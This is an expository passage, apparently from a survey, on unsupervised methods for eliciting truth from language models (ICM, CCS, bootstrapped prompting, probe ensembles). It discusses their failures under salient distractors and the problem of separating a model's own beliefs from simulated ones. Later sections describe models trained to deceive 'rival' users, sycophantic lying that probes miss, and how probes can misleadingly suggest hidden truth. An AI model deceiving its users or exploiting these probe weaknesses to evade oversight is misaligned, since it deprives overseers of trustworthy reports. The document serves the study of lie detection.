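One control suggests that the labels' coherence matters as well as their accuracy. Wen and colleagues made labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors, and these worked substantially worse as examples in a prompt. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same when predicting the opinions of national and political groups. On two sets of survey questions, equally accurate but less coherent labels led to scores about eight points lower.

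### Training an assistant without human labels

A reward model scores an assistant's responses, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce responses that score highly. Developers usually train reward models on human judgements of which response is better. Wen and colleagues instead had the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of responses using ICM. Because so many long responses wouldn't fit into one prompt, they split the data into parts, fine-tuned a copy of the model on all parts but one, and had that copy relabel the remaining part.

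On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the resulting model averaged 0.79. A reward model trained on 5,000 high-quality human labels did better on average. On two difficult parts of the test, it reached 0.66 while most of the others were near chance. With only 512 human labels, it did worse than ICM.

The two assistants trained with these reward models scored about the same overall. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. The scores came from a third reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so they reflect another model's ratings rather than people's.

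In the first version of *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported a more favourable result, with a reward model and an assistant based on the smaller Haiku models both beating their human-supervised counterparts. This advantage disappeared with the stronger model and plenty of good labels. Wen and colleagues expect it to return for future models that are far better than people at the task, but the experiment can't test that.

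### How much the logical check contributes

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tested which components of ICM matter. They measured how much of the performance gap between asking the model directly and using gold labels each simpler method recovers. For example, if the model scores 50% when asked directly and 70% with gold labels, a method that scores 66% recovers 80% of the gap.

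Prompts with a few randomly labeled examples already recovered 53% to 93%. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example scored within one point of gold examples. Random labels carry no information about the right answers, so the examples probably help by showing the model what the task is and which words to answer with.

The best simple method combined bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as the labelled examples in the next, with a step that enforces logical consistency after each round. Shrivastava and colleagues started with direct questions, then used prompts with 8 examples and finally 128. With prompting, the method recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. It recovered 91% to 99% when they repeatedly fine-tuned the model on its own corrected predictions.

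These figures don't isolate the effect of the logical check, but another result comes closer. Fine-tuning on the model's direct answers, made consistent but without bootstrapped prompts, almost matched fine-tuning on gold labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA.

The check can raise accuracy this much because it turns separate judgements into a comparison. Suppose a model tends to answer "True" and gives log odds of 2.0 to "A is better than B" and 1.5 to "B is better than A". Judged separately, both claims get the label "True", so one label is wrong. The check keeps "True" for the claim with the higher score and changes the other to "False". If A is better, both labels are now right. CCS gets the same effect by comparing the halves of a contrast pair.

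Wen and colleagues instead call mutual predictability the most important component. When they removed the logical check, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, but on Alpaca the search almost always ended up giving everything the same label. The two accounts are partly compatible, because in bootstrapping the model predicts each label from other labels, so the labels tend to become mutually predictable even though nobody computes the score. The ablation therefore casts doubt on the value of the computationally intensive search and gives the logical check a larger role on comparison tasks and maths, but it doesn't show that agreement among the labels is unimportant.

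*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical reason why bootstrapping gets so close. If a model labels statements one at a time, taking into account the labels so far, the probabilities multiply to give the joint probability of the whole labelling. A simple form of bootstrapping therefore draws labellings in proportion to their joint probability. Mutual predictability is closely related to joint probability, but each label depends on all the others instead of only on the earlier ones.

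Shrivastava and colleagues point out that, on TruthfulQA, the ICM experiments used the gold labels to decide which answers the check required to agree. For example, one question asks for the largest European city that doesn't host its country's government, and four wrong answers (London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg) all had to get the same label. If the model recognizes that one of them is wrong, the check labels the other three wrong too. This leak of the gold labels may have raised ICM's accuracy on TruthfulQA, but Wen and colleagues saw only a moderate drop when they removed the check, which also removes the leak.

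Shrivastava and colleagues also failed to reproduce ICM with the published code, using settings that its authors had confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 statements. A user without ground-truth labels wouldn't know when to stop. Each step also requires the model to reassess every statement labelled so far, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of statements. Labelling 256 statements took hours on four high-end processors, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. However, Mahbub and colleagues got ICM to work on their survey data.

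### More data doesn't help

The near-match with gold labels also depends on the size of the training set. Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 to 2,500 examples per task. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets for GSM8K and Alpaca to about 30,000, accuracy from fine-tuning on gold labels rose by about 10 percentage points. Most of the unsupervised methods didn't improve, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55% accuracy within two passes through the data. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't run ICM at this size, which would be difficult because of the computation it requires.

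They explain that a small fine-tuning run mostly brings out what the model can already do, while a large one probably teaches it something new. A model's own labels can help bring out existing abilities, but they contain little that the model doesn't already represent. If this is right, matching gold labels on 2,000 examples shows that the model needs to learn little for the benchmark, and it would be a mistake to expect the same result on tasks where it has more to learn.

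### The same idea in a probe

Mutual predictability can also be applied to activations. In a comment under *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the forum post that announced ICM, one reader describes searching for the logically consistent labelling that a linear probe can best predict on held-out examples. With 100 unlabelled training examples, this method performed nearly as well as a supervised probe on several standard datasets when tested on Llama 2 13B.

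Shrivastava and colleagues compared this probe with CCS on a few datasets and found that the two performed about equally well, both often close to the supervised ceiling. They suggest that both methods look for a direction that separates two groups of examples by a wide margin. In CCS, the confidence loss encourages this separation. If so, moving the idea back into activation space also brings back the main weakness of CCS, since a salient distractor can separate the examples just as widely.

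### Other labellings that hang together

Mutual predictability considerably narrows the set of labellings that the CCS loss allows. In the capitals example, the arbitrary labelling satisfies the logical check but has by far the lowest score in the table, because the model does not predict its three labels well from one another.

ICM's results also depend on the concepts the model associates with the task. Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, since the prompt asked only which poem was better and didn't mention this preference. They call this a failure on concepts that aren't salient to the model. The result is also somewhat encouraging, because a labelling based on the word "sun" should be very easy to predict from examples, yet the search didn't move towards it. Apparently, a predictable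 feature must also be salient before ICM uses it to assign labels. Salient distractors are still a problem, and Canavan and colleagues found that they also mislead bootstrapped prompting.

Common misconceptions are salient and predictable. Suppose the model in the example had been trained mostly on texts by people who think a country's largest city is its capital. If it assigned a probability of 0.60 to their labelling, and 0.10 each to the correct and the all-true labellings, their labelling would score −0.28 and the correct one −1.01. Neither contains a contradiction, so the logical check can't distinguish them.

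A misconception can score well even if the model gives it a lower probability than the truth. Suppose the model gives a 90% chance that the labels come from a well-informed person and a 10% chance that they come from someone who believes popular myths, and that each person labels claims in line with their beliefs nine times out of ten. Each label that fits the myths multiplies the odds of the believer by nine. After three such labels, the model gives the believer a probability of about 99%, and it predicts the next myth with a probability of about 0.9. In a set of 100 claims, the myths are then as mutually predictable as the facts. The joint probability studied by Qiu and colleagues would still favour the facts by nine to one, which is a reason to prefer it, but only if the model already gives the facts a higher probability.

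They prove an accuracy guarantee that gets stronger as the right answers become more probable under the pretrained model. If widespread errors are more probable, the guarantee is weak. The theorem assumes that some trusted labels are available, and they offer a conjecture for the case with none.

The survey experiments by Mahbub and colleagues show that a model can represent many coherent labellings. When the prompt named a country or a political party, ICM labels worked about as well as real survey answers for predicting that group's views. On questions about American politics, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0% respectively. Democrats and Republicans disagree on many of these questions, so their answers can't all follow from a single view of what is true. Coherence alone therefore doesn't distinguish popular opinion from fact. The tests don't show that ICM would produce popular opinion rather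 than fact when asked for the truth, because the prompt specified whose opinions to find.

The high accuracy on TruthfulQA's misconceptions is evidence on the other side. But the question writers knew the right answers, and a model has probably read many texts that debunk the same myths. A mistake that nearly everyone still makes would be a much harder test, but nobody could write the gold labels for it.

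## Combining several probes and adding easy labelled examples

Shrivastava and colleagues report that bootstrapped prompting came close to matching gold labels on standard benchmarks, but they call the conditions idealized. The training sets were roughly balanced between true and false, no common feature was more salient than truth, and every question had a right answer. Someone using these methods on questions that nobody can check can't assume that any of these conditions hold.

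In the study that also retested cluster normalization, Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each break one of these conditions. They tested existing methods and two repairs on these datasets. One repair combines many probes, in the hope that some of them track truth. The other adds labelled examples from a much easier task, where people can still check the answers, to the unlabelled examples from the hard task.

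### Many probes add up to one

Some evidence suggests that a model's activations contain many usable probes. The forum post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* describes training CCS 20 times, with each new direction forced to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, ruling out the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. Even untrained probes with random weights did much better than guessing.

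These 20 probes don't provide 20 independent pieces of evidence, though. When the author also tried removing only the direction from the mean activation of false statements to the mean activation of true ones, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. Twenty perpendicular directions can each contain a small part of the same vector, and a commenter suggested that the result may reflect linear algebra more than language models.

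The ensembles that Canavan and colleagues tested start from 128 or 256 probes, which are either random directions or the first principal components of the contrast-pair differences. The ensemble's score for a question is a weighted sum of the probes' scores. If δ is the difference between the two halves of a pair, the sum is

a₁(w₁·δ) + a₂(w₂·δ) + ... = (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + ...)·δ.

The right-hand side is the score of one linear probe, so an ensemble of this kind can't give any answer that a single linear probe couldn't. It helps only if the weights a₁, a₂ and so on turn the combined direction towards truth.

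### Consensus weighting

Consensus weighting chooses the weights without labels by adding the probes one at a time. Each new probe classifies the training examples and gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of them, and −1 otherwise. Without this step, probes that point in opposite directions would cancel out.

A small example with three invented probes shows what the procedure does with a strong distractor. As in the earlier cluster normalization example, truth contributes +1 or −1 to each difference and the distractor contributes +3 or −3.

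| Probe | Truth component | Distractor component | Agreement with ensemble so far | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.6 | – | 1 |
| Second | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0% | −1 |
| Third | −0.8 | 0.6 | 100% | 1 |
| Ensemble | −0.6 | 2.0 | | |

The distractor determines every answer from all three probes. In the first probe, it contributes 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to the score, while truth contributes only 0.8. The probes' votes therefore reflect the distractor, so its components have the same sign and add to 2.0, while the truth components have mixed signs and mostly cancel. The distractor then contributes 3 × 2.0 = 6.0 to the ensemble's score and truth only 0.6, so the ensemble follows the distractor even more closely than the first probe does.

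Taking a consensus of several probes would help if most of them partly tracked truth and made different mistakes. But in this two-dimensional example, only about 20% of random directions lie close enough to the truth axis for truth to determine the probe's answers.

With principal components, the vote may carry very little information. PCA makes the components' scores uncorrelated over the training set, so a new component will often agree with the ensemble on close to half of the examples. Its weight could then depend on small chance variations in the data.

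### Weighting by performance on an easy task

The other scheme needs a labelled easy dataset. It computes each probe's AUROC on that dataset, subtracts 0.5, and turns the results into weights with a softmax at a temperature of 0.1. The 0.5 cancels out, which leaves

weight of probe i = exp(AUROCᵢ / 0.1) / Σⱼ exp(AUROCⱼ / 0.1).

Each extra 0.1 of AUROC multiplies a probe's weight by about 2.7, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance. This weighting should work well against some distractors. If a principal component tracks only what a professor in the prompt thinks, and the easy dataset contains no professors, the component will be near chance there and get little weight.

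A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 is as informative as one with 0.9, because reversing its answers gives an AUROC of 0.9. But unless the user reverses them first, the formula gives it about a three-thousandth of the other probe's weight.

For the easy dataset, Canavan and colleagues used Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" statements, which compare two numbers. Using only this dataset is risky, because *How High Is 0.6?* found that probes trained on it did badly on "smaller than" statements. Canavan and colleagues tried adding more of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, but accuracy on maths problems stayed about the same in preliminary tests.

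### Do probes carry over from easy to hard?

Training on easy examples and testing on hard ones, known as easy-to-hard generalization, has worked well in other settings. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), training on easy data closed 70% to 100% of the gap between an unsupervised baseline and training on hard data, though it may help less when the test questions are much harder than the training ones. The study could also only test hard questions that people had already labelled reliably, and the models may have memorized some of the answers.

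*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* reports results for the earlier test on quirky models, in which probes are trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. Logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 75% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful behaviour. CCS recovered 54% with the same training examples, but only 15% when trained on all the examples, including Bob's. CRC-TPC recovered 54% with Alice's easy examples and 36% with all the examples.

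The choice of examples made a large difference to the unsupervised probes, which used labels only to fix the sign. The comparison doesn't show that easiness was responsible, because the easy training set also left out Bob, whose wrong answers are an obvious distractor.

Two results from 2026 are less encouraging. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a given country. Its AUROC was only 0.57 on the same kind of statement about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. Both tasks need the same knowledge, and the second probe shows that the answers were linearly available. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic expressions with two operations stayed below 0.65 on expressions with three. Word problems also take several steps, so training on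 easy number comparisons may not prepare a probe for them.

The kind of falsehood also matters. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B and found that probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the others. None of these probes detected sycophantic lying, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. A probe trained on every domain together, including sycophantic lying, did well on all of them, so a general direction existed, but finding it required labelled sycophantic examples. Probes carried over to sycophancy better in base models, which have had no further training as assistants and are the only kind Canavan and colleagues used.

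### The joint loss

The simplest way to combine easy labels with CCS is to train one probe on both:

total loss = CCS loss on the hard pairs + k · cross-entropy loss on the easy examples.

The weight k is fixed in advance. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for logistic regression, is low when the probe gives the correct label a high probability. Canavan and colleagues hoped that the CCS term would find features that are salient in the hard dataset, and that the easy labels would exclude those unrelated to truth.

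The easy labels exclude a probe that detects only the professor's opinion, since it would do no better than guessing on statements about numbers, but they don't exclude a probe that detects both truth and the opinion. Suppose a probe's score for the positive half of a hard pair is 2 times truth plus b times the professor's opinion, and the negative half gets the opposite score. Truth is ±1 and the opinion is ±3, as before. In the easy dataset the opinion is always 0.

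| b | Easy loss | CCS loss on hard pairs | Accuracy on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.014 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.0002 | 50% |

Both probes do equally well on the easy examples, because b makes no difference there. The second probe has a lower CCS loss because the opinion makes its outputs more confident, but its answers on the hard pairs depend entirely on the professor's opinion. The easy dataset would have to include professors who are sometimes wrong in order to penalize this probe. Whoever chooses the easy examples would then need to know what the distractor is, and varying a distractor across paraphrases has the same problem.

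### When something is more salient than truth

The first stress test used the GSM8K prompts from the cluster normalization retest, in which a professor's answer agrees with one of the two solutions. Canavan and colleagues also made one randomly chosen solution stand out in other ways. In one version they added extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops to it, and in another they put it in the past or future tense. All the tests with salient features used Llama 3.1 8B.

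| Added feature | Drop in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | more than 10 percentage points |
| Punctuation | less than 5 points |
| Tense | less than 2 points |

The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion does the most damage because it is the most salient feature. This is plausible, but they infer its salience from the damage. They could test this directly by measuring how much of the variance in the contrast-pair differences each added feature accounts for, since they know where they added each one.

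The next two datasets needed no additions. LIAR contains political statements whose labels for accuracy and political leaning are uncorrelated. One prompt is about whether a statement is left-wing, and another is about whether it is factually correct. With the political prompt, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels, as they should. With the factual prompt, the answers still matched the political labels better for every method except the ensembles of PCA probes.

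An 8-billion-parameter model may lack the information to determine whether many of these statements are accurate, which would lower accuracy for any method but wouldn't explain why the answers line up with politics. PCA ensembles are an exception, but an ensemble passes this comparison if its answers match the fact-checkers' labels more often than the political labels, even if it isn't very accurate.

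The other dataset, Civil Comments, contains readers' comments from news sites. Each prompt includes a claim that a comment is toxic or that it is sexually explicit. Again one feature seems to be stronger, this time toxicity. Even when the claim was about sexual explicitness, the answers of every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the sexual explicitness labels, or better.

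The PCA ensembles that avoided the distractor on LIAR failed on Civil Comments, and the prompting method that avoided it on Civil Comments failed on LIAR. Someone with labels can easily tell which method to use on each dataset, but a user without them would have two sets of answers that disagree and no way to choose between them.

### When nearly all the training examples are alike

People who want to detect rare failures, such as malicious code, will mostly have examples without the failure. To test how this imbalance affects probes, Canavan and colleagues varied the proportion of correct solutions in the GSM8K training set from 0% to 100%. Each prompt in this test contained a single solution and the claim that it was correct.

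CCS and PCA did about as well as with balanced data, or better, when all the training solutions were incorrect, but significantly worse when all of them were correct. The earlier argument about uneven labels does not account for the first result, because it implies that whole-dataset normalization should remove the truth signal in both cases.

The researchers call the first result surprising and don't explain it. It may arise because normalization depends on what the model represents as true, which can differ from the actual labels. Suppose the model represents 95% of correct solutions as true, but also 30% of incorrect ones, because it can't check every step. The earlier formula is 4p(1 − p), where p is now the proportion represented as true, so centring leaves 19% of the truth variance in a training set of correct solutions and 84% in a set of incorrect ones. The incorrect solutions represented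 as true would then still provide the contrast the probe needs. These percentages are invented, but one could estimate the real ones by asking the model whether each solution is correct.

If this explanation is right, the result won't carry over to every task. The probe would have very little to learn from a set of harmless programs that all look harmless to the model, or from a set of malicious programs that are all obviously malicious.

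A probe trained only on easy examples avoids the problem because it never uses the uneven training set. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe sequences of shell commands, the easy-example probe on Llama 3.1 70B ranked safe sequences above malicious ones with an AUROC of 0.87. The same probe reached only 0.67 on the 8B model, and no other method exceeded 0.75.

### When there is no right answer

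Some questions are too vague or too hard for a model, and others are about values. For the third test, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B the mixture of maths problems and political claims described earlier, which includes opinions on the right to bear arms.

They measured how well each method ranked the maths solutions and also its relative confidence, which compares the spread of the maths scores with the spread of all the scores together. If G stands for the maths scores and P for the political scores, then

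relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(mean of G − mean of P)²].

The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of the two sets. The next table gives some values when the maths scores have a variance of 1.

| Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All equal to the average maths score | 100% |
| Same average, half the standard deviation | 80% |
| Same average, same standard deviation | 50% |
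| All equal, but 2 points away from the average maths score | 33% |

Like the unsupervised methods, the easy-to-hard methods all stayed below 60%, even though some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. If the political and maths scores have the same average, a value below 60% means the political scores have more than 80% of the standard deviation of the maths scores, so the method's scores are nearly as confident on gun rights as on arithmetic.

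Different methods got low values for different reasons, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post on the same experiments. Some purely unsupervised methods, including CCS, learned to tell maths from politics, as in the last row of the table. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the maths solutions well but classified all the liberal statements as correct.

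The researchers admit that the mixture is unrealistic and that the large difference between the two kinds of text caused some of the failures. A mixture of solvable and unsolvable maths problems would be harder to separate by topic. But the bootstrapping result doesn't depend on the difference in topic in the same way. It would also be more worrying in practice, because the output of bootstrapping looks like a confident list of facts.

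### How much the repairs help

Neither repair works reliably. Combining probes helped on LIAR when the probes were principal components, and easy labels alone gave the best result on shell commands with the larger model. On the same commands, combining the easy labels with unsupervised methods did worse than using the labels alone. The joint loss and the ensembles weighted by easy-set performance scored 0.75 or lower, most likely because both also used the uneven training set, either to fit the probe or to find the principal components.

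Canavan and colleagues tried rescaling the probes in their ensembles so that their scores had the same variance on the training set. This should stop probes that point along high-variance directions from dominating the sum. The rescaling lowered accuracy when the prompt included the professor's opinion.

The researchers also used labels to help the fully unsupervised methods. They resolved the sign ambiguity by choosing the sign with the higher AUROC, and they used the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified maths problems. Someone without labels would have to guess both, so the reported results for these methods are, if anything, too good.

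One untested suggestion for uneven labels is to guess the labels with a weak classifier, such as the model's own direct answers, and then resample the training set until the guesses are balanced. Canavan and colleagues point out that this could run into the other two problems they describe. If the guesses follow political leaning, for instance, the new training set will be balanced between left and right but may still contain far more true statements than false ones.

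They also didn't test fine-tuning, or consistency conditions richer than those in CCS and bootstrapping. Constraints on "and" and "or" might have helped with the added punctuation, since a model is unlikely to compute whether two solutions both contain too many exclamation marks. These constraints seem less likely to help with the professor's answers. A model that treats the professor's answers to two problems as correct would probably also treat the claim that both are correct as true, so a probe that tracks the professor's answers could satisfy the constraints too.

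## Separating the model's own beliefs from simulated ones

The professor in these tests is one case of a more general problem. Language models learn to predict text written by people who disagree, so it helps them to represent what those people believe. Someone's beliefs can be coherent without being true. If the model represents them coherently too, a probe that tracks them will give opposite answers to a statement and its negation, the same answer to every paraphrase, and answers to "and" and "or" statements that fit its answers to their parts, so no constraint based on coherence alone can rule out that probe.

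Farquhar and colleagues raised this problem as a reason to doubt future repairs as well as CCS. They concede that richer constraints could remove trivial distractors such as "Banana" and "Shed", but they expect features that represent other people's beliefs to survive. They describe this as speculation, and their evidence is limited because the probes that seemed to track Alice's opinion may only have detected whether two words matched. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* acknowledges that its normalization doesn't address the difference between knowledge and simulated knowledge.

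### A handful of candidates or hundreds

Burns replied to this objection in 2022, soon after the original paper. Burns agreed that a superhuman model trained on human text would probably have a feature for what a human would say, and that CCS might well find it, but argued that there should be few such truth-like features. Representing whether an answer is true, and whether people think it is true, may help the model on a randomly chosen question. Working out what Bill Gates in particular would think rarely helps unless the prompt mentions him.

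If there are few candidates, one can list them by repeatedly running a search like CCS, each time requiring a feature uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Choosing the right one then takes little information. Three yes-or-no facts (three bits) are enough to pick one of eight candidates, and ten bits are enough for 1,024.

Burns hoped to get these bits without labels, by using questions that the model can answer and people can't. On such questions, a feature for what people would say should give a probability near 50%, while a feature for the model's own belief should give one near 0 or 1. This would separate the model's belief from the view of a well-calibrated person. But many people have confident opinions on questions they can't answer, and a feature for one of those people would also give a probability near 0 or 1. Existing probes also measure uncertainty poorly, as the test that mixed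 maths problems with political claims showed.

In a critique published the same month, Huben doubted that the list of candidates would be short. A model that can imitate the followers of hundreds of ideologies might have a candidate for each, and a majority vote among the candidates could easily be wrong. Huben allowed that the model's own knowledge might be more strongly represented than the rest, but wanted to see this tested. Farquhar and colleagues also expect a long list, because models can represent many features. Knowing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and what various superstitions hold, helps a model predict text on the internet.

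The two sides are partly counting different things. Burns counts features that are present on nearly every question, while the critics count every feature that would be useful for a model to represent at some point. A neutral prompt might bring out only a few candidates even if the model could represent hundreds. But the prompts with Alice and the professor show that a prompt can easily add another candidate, and real documents often contain people's opinions.

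Burns also guessed that current models have only one such feature, which roughly tracks what a human would say is true, and that a separate feature for the model's own belief would appear in later, superhuman models. If so, experiments on models without that second feature can't show whether anyone could identify it.

### Twenty directions, perhaps one feature

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* offers some evidence about the number of candidates. Sums of several of the 20 perpendicular CCS probes were often accurate, as were the probes themselves. If each of the 20 directions can be included in the sum or left out, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Picking one would take 20 bits, while Burns had imagined one to three.

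The post also casts doubt on how truth-like these probes are. On new questions, a CCS probe's loss was sometimes higher than 0.2, the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4. A probe with a loss this high often gives both halves of a contrast pair a high probability, or both a low one, though it can still rank the two halves correctly.

Burns replied in the comments that the 20 directions might amount to a single feature. If true statements form one cluster in activation space and false statements another, many planes will separate them. Another comment gives the simplest case, in which every true statement has the activation (1, 1, ..., 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, ..., −1). Each coordinate is then a perfect classifier, so the coordinate directions never disagree even though they are all perpendicular.

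Accuracy figures can't show whether a probe tracks the model's own beliefs or simulated ones. Two probes that are right 92% and 91% of the time could disagree on as few as 1% of the questions or as many as 17%. One would have to count the disagreements, which doesn't require labels, and then check whether they follow some person's point of view.

Burns probably has the stronger argument here, because removing only the difference-in-means direction left the probes at chance. But the datasets were standard ones with fairly uncontroversial answers. Nearly everyone agrees on whether a film review is favourable, so features for different people's beliefs would give the same answers and look like one feature. Finding only one candidate on such data is therefore weak evidence of how many there are on disputed questions.

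### Two people who disagree about one thing

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even if language models have beliefs, methods such as CCS are unlikely to find them, for both conceptual and empirical reasons. In particular, a probe can satisfy the consistency properties of knowledge without having found truth.

An example with two people shows why. Both know that copper conducts electricity. The first also knows that the Great Wall of China isn't visible from the Moon, while the second believes the popular claim that it is. The table gives the probability each assigns to some statements.

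| Statement | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Copper conducts electricity. | 1 | 1 |
| Copper does not conduct electricity. | 0 | 0 |
| The Great Wall is visible from the Moon. | 0 | 1 |
| The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon. | 1 | 0 |
| Copper conducts electricity and the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. | 0 | 1 |
| Copper conducts electricity or the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. | 1 | 1 |

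A probe that reproduced either column would have a CCS loss of zero. Both columns also obey the sum rule for "and" and "or", which is 1 + 0 = 0 + 1 for the first person and 1 + 1 = 1 + 1 for the second. The columns would remain equally coherent if one reworded the statements or added a thousand more on which the two people agree, with all their negations and compounds. The same problem arose in counting labellings, where logic ruled out no set of answers to independent questions.

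Under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds between two candidates by the ratio of its probabilities under each. Suppose a reference book is right nine times out of ten. Whichever column is correct, there is a 90% chance that the book lists copper as a conductor of electricity, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If the book lists the Great Wall as not visible from the Moon, that entry has a probability of 0.9 if the first column is correct and 0.1 if the second is, so the odds shift towards the first column by a factor of nine. An entry about the "and" statement in the table would have the same effect, because that statement's truth depends on the one about the Great Wall. Only information about the disputed statement, or about something connected with it, can change the odds between the two people.

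Labelling a random sample of statements is an inefficient way to choose between candidates that rarely disagree. If two candidates disagree on 1% of statements, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one they disagree on. If they disagree on 0.1%, the chance is about 10%. It is better to find the statements they disagree on and look up whether those are true.

That works for the Great Wall because somebody knows the answer. It fails for the most important pair of candidates in superhuman models, "what experts believe" and "what the model has worked out". These agree when the experts and the model are both right. If the experts are mistaken and the model isn't, an expert labelling the question in good faith will label it wrongly, which favours the feature for expert opinion.

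Labels also record what is true, which may differ from what the model believes. If the model has absorbed the myth about the Great Wall, a correct label selects the first column although the second matches the model's belief. This is fine if the goal is only to get correct answers, but it matters for detecting lies, since a model that repeats a myth it believes isn't lying. Farquhar and colleagues note that nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think the model knows.

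### Training on cases where the candidates differ

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how much such cases can matter when labels are available. In the experiment, the system prompt gives the value of a flag, either 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| User | True value | Prescribed answer |
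|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The true value and the prescribed answer are the same in every conversation with an ally. A probe trained only on those conversations gets the same labels whether the researcher means it to detect the truth or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals, the two labels are always opposite. The probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer therefore add up to 1, because reversing the labels turns every correctly ranked pair into an incorrectly ranked one.

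A probe might also succeed by detecting which letter the model is about to write. To prevent this, the user's message specifies two letters that stand for 0 and 1, chosen at random for each conversation.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it gave rivals a false answer every time. At the model's final layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth in conversations with rivals, across three separately trained versions of the model. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 in all three. The truth could therefore still be decoded from the same activations, although the first figure alone might suggest that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

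Both probes are logistic regressions trained with labels, so the result doesn't fix CCS. Pooling conversations with allies and rivals without labels wouldn't fix it either, because truth and the prescribed answer are both yes-or-no features of the pooled data, and the theorems about the CCS loss apply to both. Jayabahu also points out that the better probe needs labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which a developer may not have until they catch a model doing it.

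The better probe was trained on roughly 700 examples and the other on roughly 350, and Jayabahu didn't compare them with equal amounts of data. Data size seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, since more conversations with allies still wouldn't show which of the two labels to follow.

Training on allies alone doesn't always produce a reversed probe. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the true value was, and their ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In a simpler version of the game, without the changing letters, Jayabahu tested two probes on Llama-3.1-8B under one wording of the system prompt. One had been trained under that wording and the other under a different one. Both were perfect on new conversations with allies, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Good results on cases where two candidates agree therefore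 don't show which candidate a probe has found.

The system prompt states the value of the flag, so the successful probe may be reading a copy of the prompt rather than a belief. One variant tests this by giving the lengths of two queues and a rule for deriving the value from them. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive, the probe trained on both kinds of user could read a stated value by layer 4, but when the value had to be derived, it was at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000. The delay suggests that the model was computing the value.

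But this was a new probe, trained on the queue problems. When Jayabahu reused directions learned from stated values on a reward-trained Gemma model, their AUROC on the queue problems fell as low as 0.282. A direction can perfectly separate true from false in one setting and do worse than chance in a closely related one, so it is hard to call that direction the model's belief about what is true.

### Finding out which beliefs the model uses

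The model's behaviour is another source of information. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. On their account, a model has an internal representation of truth if it can tag sentences as true or false and uses these tags to work out what to write.

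Researchers look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't carry over. Economists can pay someone for an accurate forecast. If a person states a probability x and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't, the expected payment is highest when x is the probability they actually believe. A language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care. However, researchers can change its activations and see how its output changes, which they can't easily do with a person.

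Accuracy and coherence don't separate the model's own beliefs from those of a well-informed person it represents. Uniformity may not either, if it means that the same representation works across many subjects, since a representation of what an encyclopedia's editors believe could do that too. Telling the two apart therefore depends mostly on the use criterion.

But models also use simulated beliefs. When a model writes dialogue for a character, its representation of what that character believes should affect what the character says. Schouten and colleagues found that moving a premise's activations towards "false" made the model assign lower probability to the conclusions the premise supports. One would expect this result whether the direction represents the model's own belief or what the narrator of the text accepts.

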